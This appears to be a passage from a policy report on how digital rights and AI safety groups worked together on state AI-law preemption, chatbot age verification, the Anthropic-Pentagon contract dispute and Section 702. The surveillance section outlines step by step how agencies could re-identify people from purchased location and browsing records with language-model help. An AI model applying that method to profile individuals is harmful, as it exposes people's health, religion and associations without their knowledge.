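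Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz. The compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including child safety laws, as long as they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. ARI replied that a law written specifically for AI would probably fail that test. Its example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes ARI's statement and a separate one from EFF, which opposed a moratorium of any length.

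Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day or so and joined the Democrats who wanted to remove the whole provision. At about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (EPIC, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium*, 2025). Cruz himself voted with the majority, so the moratorium had been much less unpopular among senators than the margin suggests.

Conservative opposition explains most of this result. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes weeks of pressure from Republicans who distrusted large technology companies. One of them, the activist Mike Davis, texted Trump urging him to stay neutral. Blackburn acted mainly because of Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign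 for children's online safety, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025).

Advocacy groups may have helped at the end by persuading Blackburn that the compromise would not protect the laws she cared about. Encode and ARI were making that argument together with children's groups. EFF's broader defence of state power probably mattered less to her. AI safety groups gained a great deal from the moratorium's defeat, because it left California able to enforce SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed three months later.

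### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. More than 200 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) on November 19. EPIC, Access Now and the Center for Democracy and Technology again signed alongside Encode. ARI did not sign this time, but the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, joined the signatories. EFF sent its own letter objecting to preemption through the defence bill, a standalone bill or an executive order. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill in December, again after opposition from both parties.

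Trump signed an executive order four days after the final text of that bill appeared. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out indirect methods:

- The attorney general would create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would identify "onerous" state laws, and states that had them would lose some of their broadband money.
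- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state rules.
- Trump's advisers would draft a bill to preempt state laws that conflicted with the order.

The order exempts state child safety laws from the advisers' bill, but not state laws against discrimination or frontier AI laws. The only state law it criticises specifically is Colorado's, which restricts algorithmic discrimination and which EFF had called "far from perfect" but worth defending. The exemption suggests that the administration had learned from its defeat in July not to fight over child safety. However, it covered only the proposed legislation, and the task force could still sue over a child safety law.

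Congress did not vote on the order, so no coalition could have stopped it the way one had helped stop the moratorium.

### The Great American AI Act

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that imposed "undue burdens" on AI, while leaving states some authority (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

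For three years, the draft would have let states regulate how people deploy AI but not how companies develop it. In return, the largest developers would have faced federal transparency rules similar to those in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. This could have divided the two movements. EFF has long wanted legislators to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves, which is roughly what the draft would have let states do. But the existential risk community would have lost the state laws it had just won.

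Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition letter of June 18, argues that rules on deploying AI could not be kept separate from rules on developing it. If a state forbids chatbots to explain how to build a biological weapon, or forbids lending software to discriminate by race, the letter argues, a company can comply only by changing how it trains the model, so its lawyers can say that the state is regulating development. To support this civil rights argument, the letter cites what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote about catastrophic risks in their safety policies as evidence that filters added after training are a weak defence.

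The coalition exaggerated when it wrote that nearly every rule about an AI's behaviour works this way, since a state could require a human to review each loan refusal without requiring changes to the model. But the letter's practical point does not depend on that claim. A state attorney general with a small budget may drop a case if a rich company can spend years arguing over what counts as development.

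More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, also asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode, Demand Progress and others collected thousands of signatures from voters in Trahan's home state, according to ARI's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*.

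In July the sponsors introduced a revised bill with narrower preemption. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as a national, risk-based framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered it an improvement because it required safety frameworks and independent assessments, but still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, had said in a commentary on the June draft that Congress should not pass it, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

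These responses show that the alliance could split over a federal law that preempts state laws. Someone who worries mainly about frontier models may prefer a strong federal law to the state laws it replaces. A privacy group would gain little from such a law and would have to trust the courts to keep the preemption narrow.

In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the midterm elections. Axios had predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, they would probably work from their own party's plan instead of Trahan's deal with Obernolte.

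### Who signed with whom

The table shows selected signatories of five letters to Congress.

| Letter | Digital rights groups | AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights groups, June 2025 | EFF, ACLU, EPIC, Access Now, Fight for the Future | None |
| Demand Progress coalition, June 25, 2025 | EPIC, Access Now, Fight for the Future | Encode, ARI |
| Children's safety coalition, June 30, 2025 | Access Now, Oakland Privacy | Encode, ARI, Future of Life Institute |
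| Demand Progress coalition, November 2025 | EPIC, Access Now, Fight for the Future | Encode, Alliance for Secure AI |
| Demand Progress coalition, June 2026 | Access Now, Fight for the Future | Alliance for Secure AI |

Four of the five letters had signatories from both movements. This was more cooperation than on any earlier American law, but it was shallow. Signing took little effort, and each coalition had dozens of members or more, most of them unions, children's charities and consumer groups. Some of the best-known organisations hardly took part. EFF and the ACLU signed only the letter that had no AI safety groups, and the Future of Life Institute signed only the one about children.

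EFF could write to Congress itself, so it did not need to join these coalitions. It may also have disliked some of the state laws the coalitions defended. The June 2026 letter cites AB 1064, a California bill on chatbots and children, as an example of how companies attack reasonable rules. A year earlier, EFF had told California's legislature that the bill was unconstitutional.

### How an age check works

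Legislators had serious reasons to regulate chatbots. Some chatbots had held sexual conversations with children, and families had sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers who used their products. AB 1064 would have kept companies from offering children chatbots that posed certain risks. The GUARD Act, a federal bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would have banned AI companions for minors altogether. As introduced, it also required chatbot companies to verify every user's age, and asking for a date of birth would not have been enough.

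A company that must treat children differently has to find out which users are children. EFF's *Concerns with Legislature’s Approach to Young People’s Online Safety* (2025) describes the main methods and their problems.

| Method | What the user gives up | EFF's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Look the person up in a data broker's records | Enough details to find the right record | It pays an industry that profiles people without their consent |
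| Estimate age from the person's face | A photograph or video | The software makes more mistakes with some races and with transgender people |
| Inspect a government identity document | Usually a name, photograph, date of birth and document number | Some adults have no document, and a child can borrow a parent's |
| Receive a signal from the person's phone or computer | An age entered on the device | Poorer families often share one device |

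Companies often combine the methods, and even a modest error rate can then affect many users. Suppose a chatbot has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 who are minors. The company scans every face, and the software misclassifies 5% of the adults as minors and 10% of the minors as adults. Then 45,000 adults must upload an identity document or lose access, while 10,000 minors get in anyway. The company could catch more of those minors by requiring a document from anyone who looks under 25, but many more adults would then have to provide one.

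All million people have to submit to the check, and they cannot verify what happens to their data afterwards. EFF pointed to a company that checked identities for TikTok, Uber and X and exposed people's driving licences. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and crimes, so if a chatbot company linked those conversations to a verified name, a hacker or a police officer could learn much more than from a social media account.

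### EFF's case on speech, and its limits

EFF's other main argument was about free expression. Children have First Amendment rights, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that restricted sales of violent video games to them. EFF also feared that if companies were liable for harm to children, they would avoid subjects such as sexuality and abuse. EFF had heard from thousands of young people, some of whom had first learned online that what was happening to them at home was abuse.

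EFF noted that federal courts had blocked age verification laws in six states, including Texas. But six weeks after its letter, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required age checks on pornographic websites. The decision made it less certain that courts would block such bills, as EFF had predicted, but it did not settle whether a state may require age checks for a general chatbot, since most of a chatbot's output is lawful for children to read.

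EFF instead proposed a privacy law that limited how much data companies collect about everyone. This would reduce manipulative advertising, but it would do little for a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to commit suicide, because that harm comes from the conversation itself. The final text of another California bill, SB 243, came closer to addressing this harm by requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with users of any age who express suicidal thoughts. Such a rule needs no age check, but it would not help with material that only adults may legally see.

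In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, which he thought might lead companies to bar minors from chatbots entirely. He also signed AB 1043, which requires phones and computers to collect the user's age during set-up and pass an age range to apps. This reveals much less than an identity document, but EFF opposed the bill as well.

A follow-up bill in 2026, AB 1856, would have extended the age signals to web browsers and websites. Legislators removed that part, which EFF had objected to, and kept an exemption for open-source developers. EFF then withdrew its opposition and thanked the bill's author for working "in good faith" (Alajaji 2026, *A.B. 1856*). The withdrawal is what one would expect if conflicting policy tools were the main obstacle. But EFF did not go on to support the bill, and it still thinks AB 1043 is unconstitutional. The case is good evidence that early talks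 can end a group's opposition, but weaker evidence that they can win its support.

### Encode and the children's groups

AI safety groups became involved in child safety largely through the preemption fights. Encode and ARI helped lead the June 30 letter, and the Future of Life Institute signed it. The letter defended the states' power to pass laws protecting children online but did not ask for age checks. Adam Billen of Encode explained in Common Sense Media's announcement that technology companies could stall bills in Congress, so people depended on the states for what protection they had. That reasoning applies equally to frontier AI laws. But anyone who defends state child safety laws as a whole also defends some that EFF considers dangerous.

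Encode had started much closer to EFF's concerns. Sneha Revanur, a California high school student, founded it in 2020 as Encode Justice to oppose Proposition 25, a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. These assessments use a defendant's record and other facts to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Revanur objected that the algorithms could reproduce the racial bias in their data. Voters rejected the measure that November.

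Encode later took up catastrophic risks, and sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, but kept working on its earlier subjects. Its statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* found common ground by calling for legislators to be able to respond to "rapidly emerging risks from AI", a phrase that covers both biased algorithms and biological weapons.

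In the 2010s, the connection between EFF and AI safety depended heavily on Peter Eckersley. Encode's commitment is institutional, so it should more easily survive any one employee leaving. But Encode's closest partners in these campaigns were groups for children and young people, not privacy lawyers, and it has connected AI safety more firmly to child protection than to digital rights.

### Whether AI safety should seek a broad base

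In 2026 members of the AI safety movement argued about whether to build more alliances of this kind. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that they should. A protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco that March drew at most a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued that people would turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and blamed the problems in all four areas on a few executives and investors who have too much power and answer to no one. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, said that campaigners should "take side roads to get to the destination".

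The commentator Anton Leicht disagreed. He thought the movement's main strengths were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could damage both. He also feared that a movement that took up everyone's complaints would end up dropping existential risk.

The preemption fights offer some support to each side. A campaign mostly about children, artists and states' rights saved the states' power to regulate frontier models, which experts on extinction risk could not have done alone. But in his order a few months later, Trump promised to spare child safety laws and made no such promise about frontier AI laws. This is close to what Leicht feared, since politicians can satisfy the popular part of a coalition and ignore the rest.

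The popular cause that AI safety campaigners choose would also affect their relations with digital rights groups. If they recruit parents by supporting age verification, EFF will oppose them. But EFF has campaigned for more than 30 years on surveillance, which is also on McCoy's list, and could teach them a lot about it.

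## Government surveillance with AI: the Anthropic dispute and Section 702, 2026

In early 2026, a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense gave both movements a reason to campaign on surveillance. Digital rights groups supported the company in court. In March, three AI safety groups joined a campaign over Section 702, the foreign surveillance law under which the government also collects Americans' messages.

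### The contract dispute

The department first used Anthropic's model, Claude, in late 2024 through Palantir, the surveillance contractor that Peter Thiel co-founded. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic, according to The Washington Times (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack without a person's approval. The department began objecting to these limits around September 2025.

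Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company thought AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and considered domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Eckersley had made much the same point about reliability to military planners in 2018. Any digital rights group might have made the objection to surveillance.

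Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

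The department's position had some merit. Congress and the courts, not a supplier, decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and a commander needs to know that a model will keep working during an operation. But the department could have addressed these concerns by ending the contract, and Amodei had promised to help it move to another supplier. The supply chain label went much further. It comes from laws against suppliers who might sabotage government systems, and it also threatened Anthropic's business with other companies.

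### Conflicting court rulings

Hegseth had used two laws. Challenges under one of them go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court (Judge Rita Lin) | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court (three judges) |
| Law Hegseth used | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
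| Ruling | August 27: the label was unlawful | September 25: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic? | Yes | No |

Lin temporarily blocked the label on March 26. Fortune (2026) quotes her warning that the government's measures could "cripple Anthropic". The government appealed that order on April 2, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026). In August, Lin issued a permanent ruling in Anthropic's favor. MeriTalk reports that she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process, but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that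 the government was expected to fight this ruling too.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk to national security, and he took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Judge Henderson dissented. Together, the rulings meant that the department could keep Claude out of its own systems but could not blacklist Anthropic across the government.

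On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for this prediction, since appeals courts refuse most such requests.

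The judges also disagreed about the facts. Katsas worried that a model might refuse to work, whereas Lin thought the limits on surveillance and weapons existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. If Lin was right, the military had less to fear from Anthropic than Katsas supposed, but Americans also had less protection than the public argument suggested, because the company could not have stopped the department from breaking its promise.

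### What digital rights groups told the courts

EFF signed two briefs in the San Francisco case. It filed the first in March with other groups, including the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which defends free speech. The second, *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), followed in June. Besides EFF and FIRE, its signatories were the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank; the First Amendment Lawyers Association; and Chamber of Progress, the industry association that had opposed California's SB 1047.

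The groups argued that Anthropic's decisions about what Claude will and will not do are a form of expression, so making the company remove a safeguard forces it to express something else. They also argued that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would be unconstitutional whether or not software design counts as speech. Much of the evidence for this came from officials. An under secretary had called the company's public statements "openly hostile", and Hegseth had complained about its ideology.

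The argument about design resembles EFF's case for Daniel Bernstein, but the groups did not cite *Bernstein* in June. They relied on later decisions, including *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection of posts as expression. Lin accepted the argument about retaliation but, according to EFF, left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

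Groups in the existential risk community that want binding rules for frontier models gained more from the narrow ruling than they would have from a complete victory for EFF's theory. If safeguards are speech, a developer could argue that a law requiring them compels speech just as much as an order to remove them does. If SB 1047 had become law, a company could have used that argument against its ban on releasing dangerous models. A court might still have upheld the ban, since the government may restrict speech for a strong enough reason, but the state would have had to prove that it had such a reason.

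The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) filed their brief in Washington. According to the ACLU's summary, they defended Anthropic's right to speak by explaining why its warnings mattered. They argued that AI can reveal intimate facts from large collections of data, discourage people from speaking, and help officials single out particular groups. They said American privacy law was too weak to prevent this, so the public needed to hear from a company that understood the technology. Both organisations also asked for legislation, and they support the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would close the data broker loophole.

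A judge with no opinion about surveillance could accept EFF and FIRE's argument, because retaliating against speech is wrong whatever its subject. The ACLU and CDT's arguments were more useful to Congress. In both courts, the groups were defending an AI company with many ties to the existential risk community, but none of the arguments in their briefs depended on whether advanced AI might cause extinction.

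### Why EFF did not want to rely on Anthropic

In September, EFF (2026) applauded Lin's decision but thought it did little about the larger problem. EFF did not want "a few powerful people" at the military and an AI company to decide in closed negotiations how much surveillance the public faces. It blamed Congress for failing to pass privacy laws, which left people dependent on what companies were willing to do. It also declined to call Anthropic morally beyond reproach and did not rule out that the company might help with some surveillance under other conditions.

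The facts of the case support this reservation. Anthropic had already loosened some of its terms for national security customers and could loosen them further. The department can buy from a competitor that sets no such limits. The contract protected only Americans, and only from surveillance that used Claude. A statute would bind the department whichever model it used, and it would give people who were unlawfully surveilled a stronger claim in court than a contract they had not signed.

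Contractual limits are still better than none. In March, EFF (2026) wrote that if Congress would not protect privacy, companies must be free to set their own limits without punishment. Anthropic's refusal also turned a private negotiation into a public argument, which gave campaigners for a new law an example to cite.

### How AI turns bought records into a profile

The department was demanding only lawful uses, so the dispute mattered mainly because so much surveillance is lawful. Phone apps and websites collect data about their users, and companies called data brokers resell it. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but federal agencies buy similar records from brokers without one. This practice is known as the data broker loophole.

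A single purchase may look harmless, because the records often carry an advertising number instead of a name. An agency could identify the person as follows:

1. It buys location records and finds where each phone spends its nights and its working days.
2. It looks for rare combinations. Suppose 50 phones spend the night in one apartment building, and one phone in 500 in the city spends its days at a certain hospital. If one of the 50 does so, the chance that any of the other 49 does too is only about 9%.
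3. It matches the home and workplace to a name, using address and employment records that brokers also sell.
4. It adds browsing records that carry the same advertising number or the person's email address.
5. A language model reads the web pages and any public posts, and infers things that appear in no single record.
6. The agency repeats the process for everyone in the database, then searches the results.

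EFF gives the example of inferring that someone belongs to a mosque because they visited its website, followed its social media accounts, and were nearby during services. Each fact is weak evidence by itself, but together they are strong evidence. The same methods could reveal a person's medical conditions, political opinions or sexual partners. AI can also help link an anonymous account to its owner.

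The first four steps need no recent AI, and advertisers have joined records this way for years. Language models mainly make it cheaper to interpret the results. As a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst earns $100,000 a year and needs two hours to study one person's records. Studying a million people would take 2 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 analysts, and would cost $100 million. If a model did the same work for 10 cents a person, it would cost $100,000. The *Malicious Use* report predicted that AI would remove the cost of analysts as an obstacle to surveillance.

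Profiles built by software can also be wrong. A phone located near a mosque may belong to the man who runs the shop next door, and a visitor to the mosque's website may be a student writing an essay. People in a secret database can't challenge such errors the way a defendant can challenge evidence in court, because they never learn what the software concluded.

Unlike advertisers, the government can arrest people or put them on a watch list. This difference weakens one possible defense of the purchases, that it makes little sense to deny the government data that any advertiser can buy.

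### The letter of March 19

Section 702 was due to expire in the spring, and privacy groups had long wanted to attach reforms to its renewal. They already had a wide coalition. The ACLU and CDT signed a letter that the Brennan Center (2025) published in December, as did the conservative group Americans for Prosperity.

On March 19, 2026, 16 days after Hegseth's determination, a larger group of 133 organisations wrote to Congress. Demand Progress and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog organisation, had collected the signatures. Demand Progress' *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress* (2026) lists the ACLU, EPIC, Access Now, CDT and Fight for the Future among the signatories. It also lists three AI safety groups: the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI.

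The signatories asked Congress to close the data broker loophole before it renewed Section 702. The two issues are legally separate, since agencies do not need Section 702 to buy data, but campaigners linked them for tactical reasons. A standalone bill to ban the purchases could sit in committee for years, whereas supporters of Section 702 needed Congress to renew it by a deadline and might accept a ban in return for votes. In their letter, which Demand Progress (2026) published, the signatories called the renewal "the best opportunity yet" for this Congress to protect privacy.

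The Anthropic dispute gave the campaign a new argument. Demand Progress said the Pentagon was requiring its AI contractors to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. The day before the letter, FBI Director Kash Patel acknowledged that the bureau buys location data. The signatories wrote that "we should all share the fear" of AI surveillance on an unprecedented scale.

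This cooperation is what one would expect if different threat models had kept the movements apart. The danger was a powerful institution using AI, which digital rights groups have long feared. Members of the existential risk community who worry about a permanent dictatorship could also fear it. The letter did not require concessions from either side. Privacy groups could support it and still reject identity checks for cloud customers, which AI safety groups remained free to favor.

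EFF did not sign the March letter, although it supports closing the loophole. It has not publicly explained why, but it may have had ordinary reasons. It often writes to Congress alone, and it had also stayed out of Demand Progress's letters on federal preemption. It did sign a Demand Progress letter on Section 702 in November, so it had no fixed objection to the organiser. Its absence is therefore poor evidence that it was avoiding AI safety groups. Several prominent organisations on the AI safety side also did not sign, including the Center for AI Safety, MIRI and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

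### The lapse of Section 702

In late April the House passed a three-year renewal without the reforms the signatories wanted. Forty-two Democrats voted for it despite the March letter, according to Demand Progress' *100+ Civil Society Groups Ask Dems to Reject Trump and Support Privacy* (2026). The renewal did not become law, and a 45-day extension was due to run out on June 12.

On June 1, a coalition called for requiring a court order before officials search the collected messages for Americans, closing the data broker loophole, narrowing the definition of the companies that must hand over messages, and strengthening the role of the outside lawyers who advise the secret surveillance court (EPIC, 2026).

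Trump then hurt the law's prospects more than its opponents had by choosing Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for a short time. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for the law collapsed as a result. Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12. Free Press Action, one of the groups in the campaign, also blamed Republican leaders for preferring a lapse to a vote on reforms. Under either explanation, the three AI safety groups, which supplied about 2% of the signatures on one letter, had little influence on the lapse.

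The lapse also had a limited effect. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the surveillance court approves the programme for a year at a time and had done so in March. The Brennan Center calculates that the agencies can keep collecting messages until March 17, 2027. Agencies also kept buying data from brokers, because those purchases never depended on the law.

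Supporters of Section 702 had evidence for their position. The government credits the programme with contributing to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. The FBI's searches for Americans' messages fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, and Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval rules into law that year. Searches rose to 7,413 in 2025, an increase of about 34% that the intelligence director's office called slight. The large fall since 2022 still suggests that internal rules can reduce searches, but the officials who control those rules could relax them, and a warrant requirement would be harder to undo.

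A warrant requirement would protect only Americans. The programme had an estimated 349,823 foreign targets in 2025, and the agencies could still search the messages of people outside the United States without a warrant. Even winning the requirement in full would not solve the main problem for European members of the digital rights movement.

### The fight over renewal

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Some Democrats who support Section 702 wanted to renew it before then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned that a renewal in early 2027 would produce "a very different 702". Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said the plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Three senior officials, including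 the attorney general, told Congress that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad.

The Democratic senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant requirement for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. Reformers therefore had good reason to wait. On November 12, EFF, the ACLU, the Brennan Center and two dozen other groups asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill, and again called for a warrant requirement and an end to the data broker loophole. Writing for EFF eight days later, Guariglia (2026) repeated the procedural objection in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*. In early December it was still unclear whether the final defence bill would include the renewal.

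There is no good evidence that AI safety groups took part in this round. In March, Demand Progress called the signatories "AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups" and put the Future of Life Institute among the eight it named first. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), the November announcement, mentions only privacy advocates in its title and names no organisation that works on AI safety. This is weaker evidence than a refusal would be, because the November letter had 27 signatories instead of 133, and the missing groups included many unions and civil rights groups that had not lost interest in surveillance.

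The defence bill also gives the two movements different things to lobby for. Supporters of tracking AI chips hope to add the Chip Security Act to it, while privacy groups object to using it to pass surveillance powers that Congress has not properly debated. Congress could satisfy both by including the chip measures and leaving out Section 702. But campaigners who defend adding the contested chip measures to a must-pass bill will find it awkward to condemn adding Section 702 on procedural grounds.

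### Whether the alliance will last

The cooperation began before the Anthropic dispute. In 2025, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI joined Demand Progress in opposing federal preemption. The Future of Life Institute did not, so it was the newcomer in March 2026.

The collaboration so far is best described as a working relationship between a few AI safety groups and one organiser. It is sturdier than EFF's earlier link through Eckersley because it involves several organisations, but it has mostly produced signatures. A lasting alliance would also produce joint legal work, shared staff or campaigning that continued after news coverage had faded, and the surveillance campaign has not yet led to any of these.

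The Anthropic dispute probably explains why the institute joined when it did. For a few weeks, concerns about AI safeguards and concerns about privacy supported the same position, and both were front-page news. By November, Congress was again arguing about warrants and the timing of a vote, subjects on which AI safety groups have no special knowledge.

AI safety researchers could contribute on data brokers by testing how accurately current models can identify people from bought records, at what cost, and how fast that is changing. Legislators need this information to decide whether the loophole is urgent, and the researchers already run similar tests for biological weapons and hacking. If the new Congress takes up Section 702 before the court's approval ends in March 2027, such tests would help the campaign more than three additional signatures on a letter.
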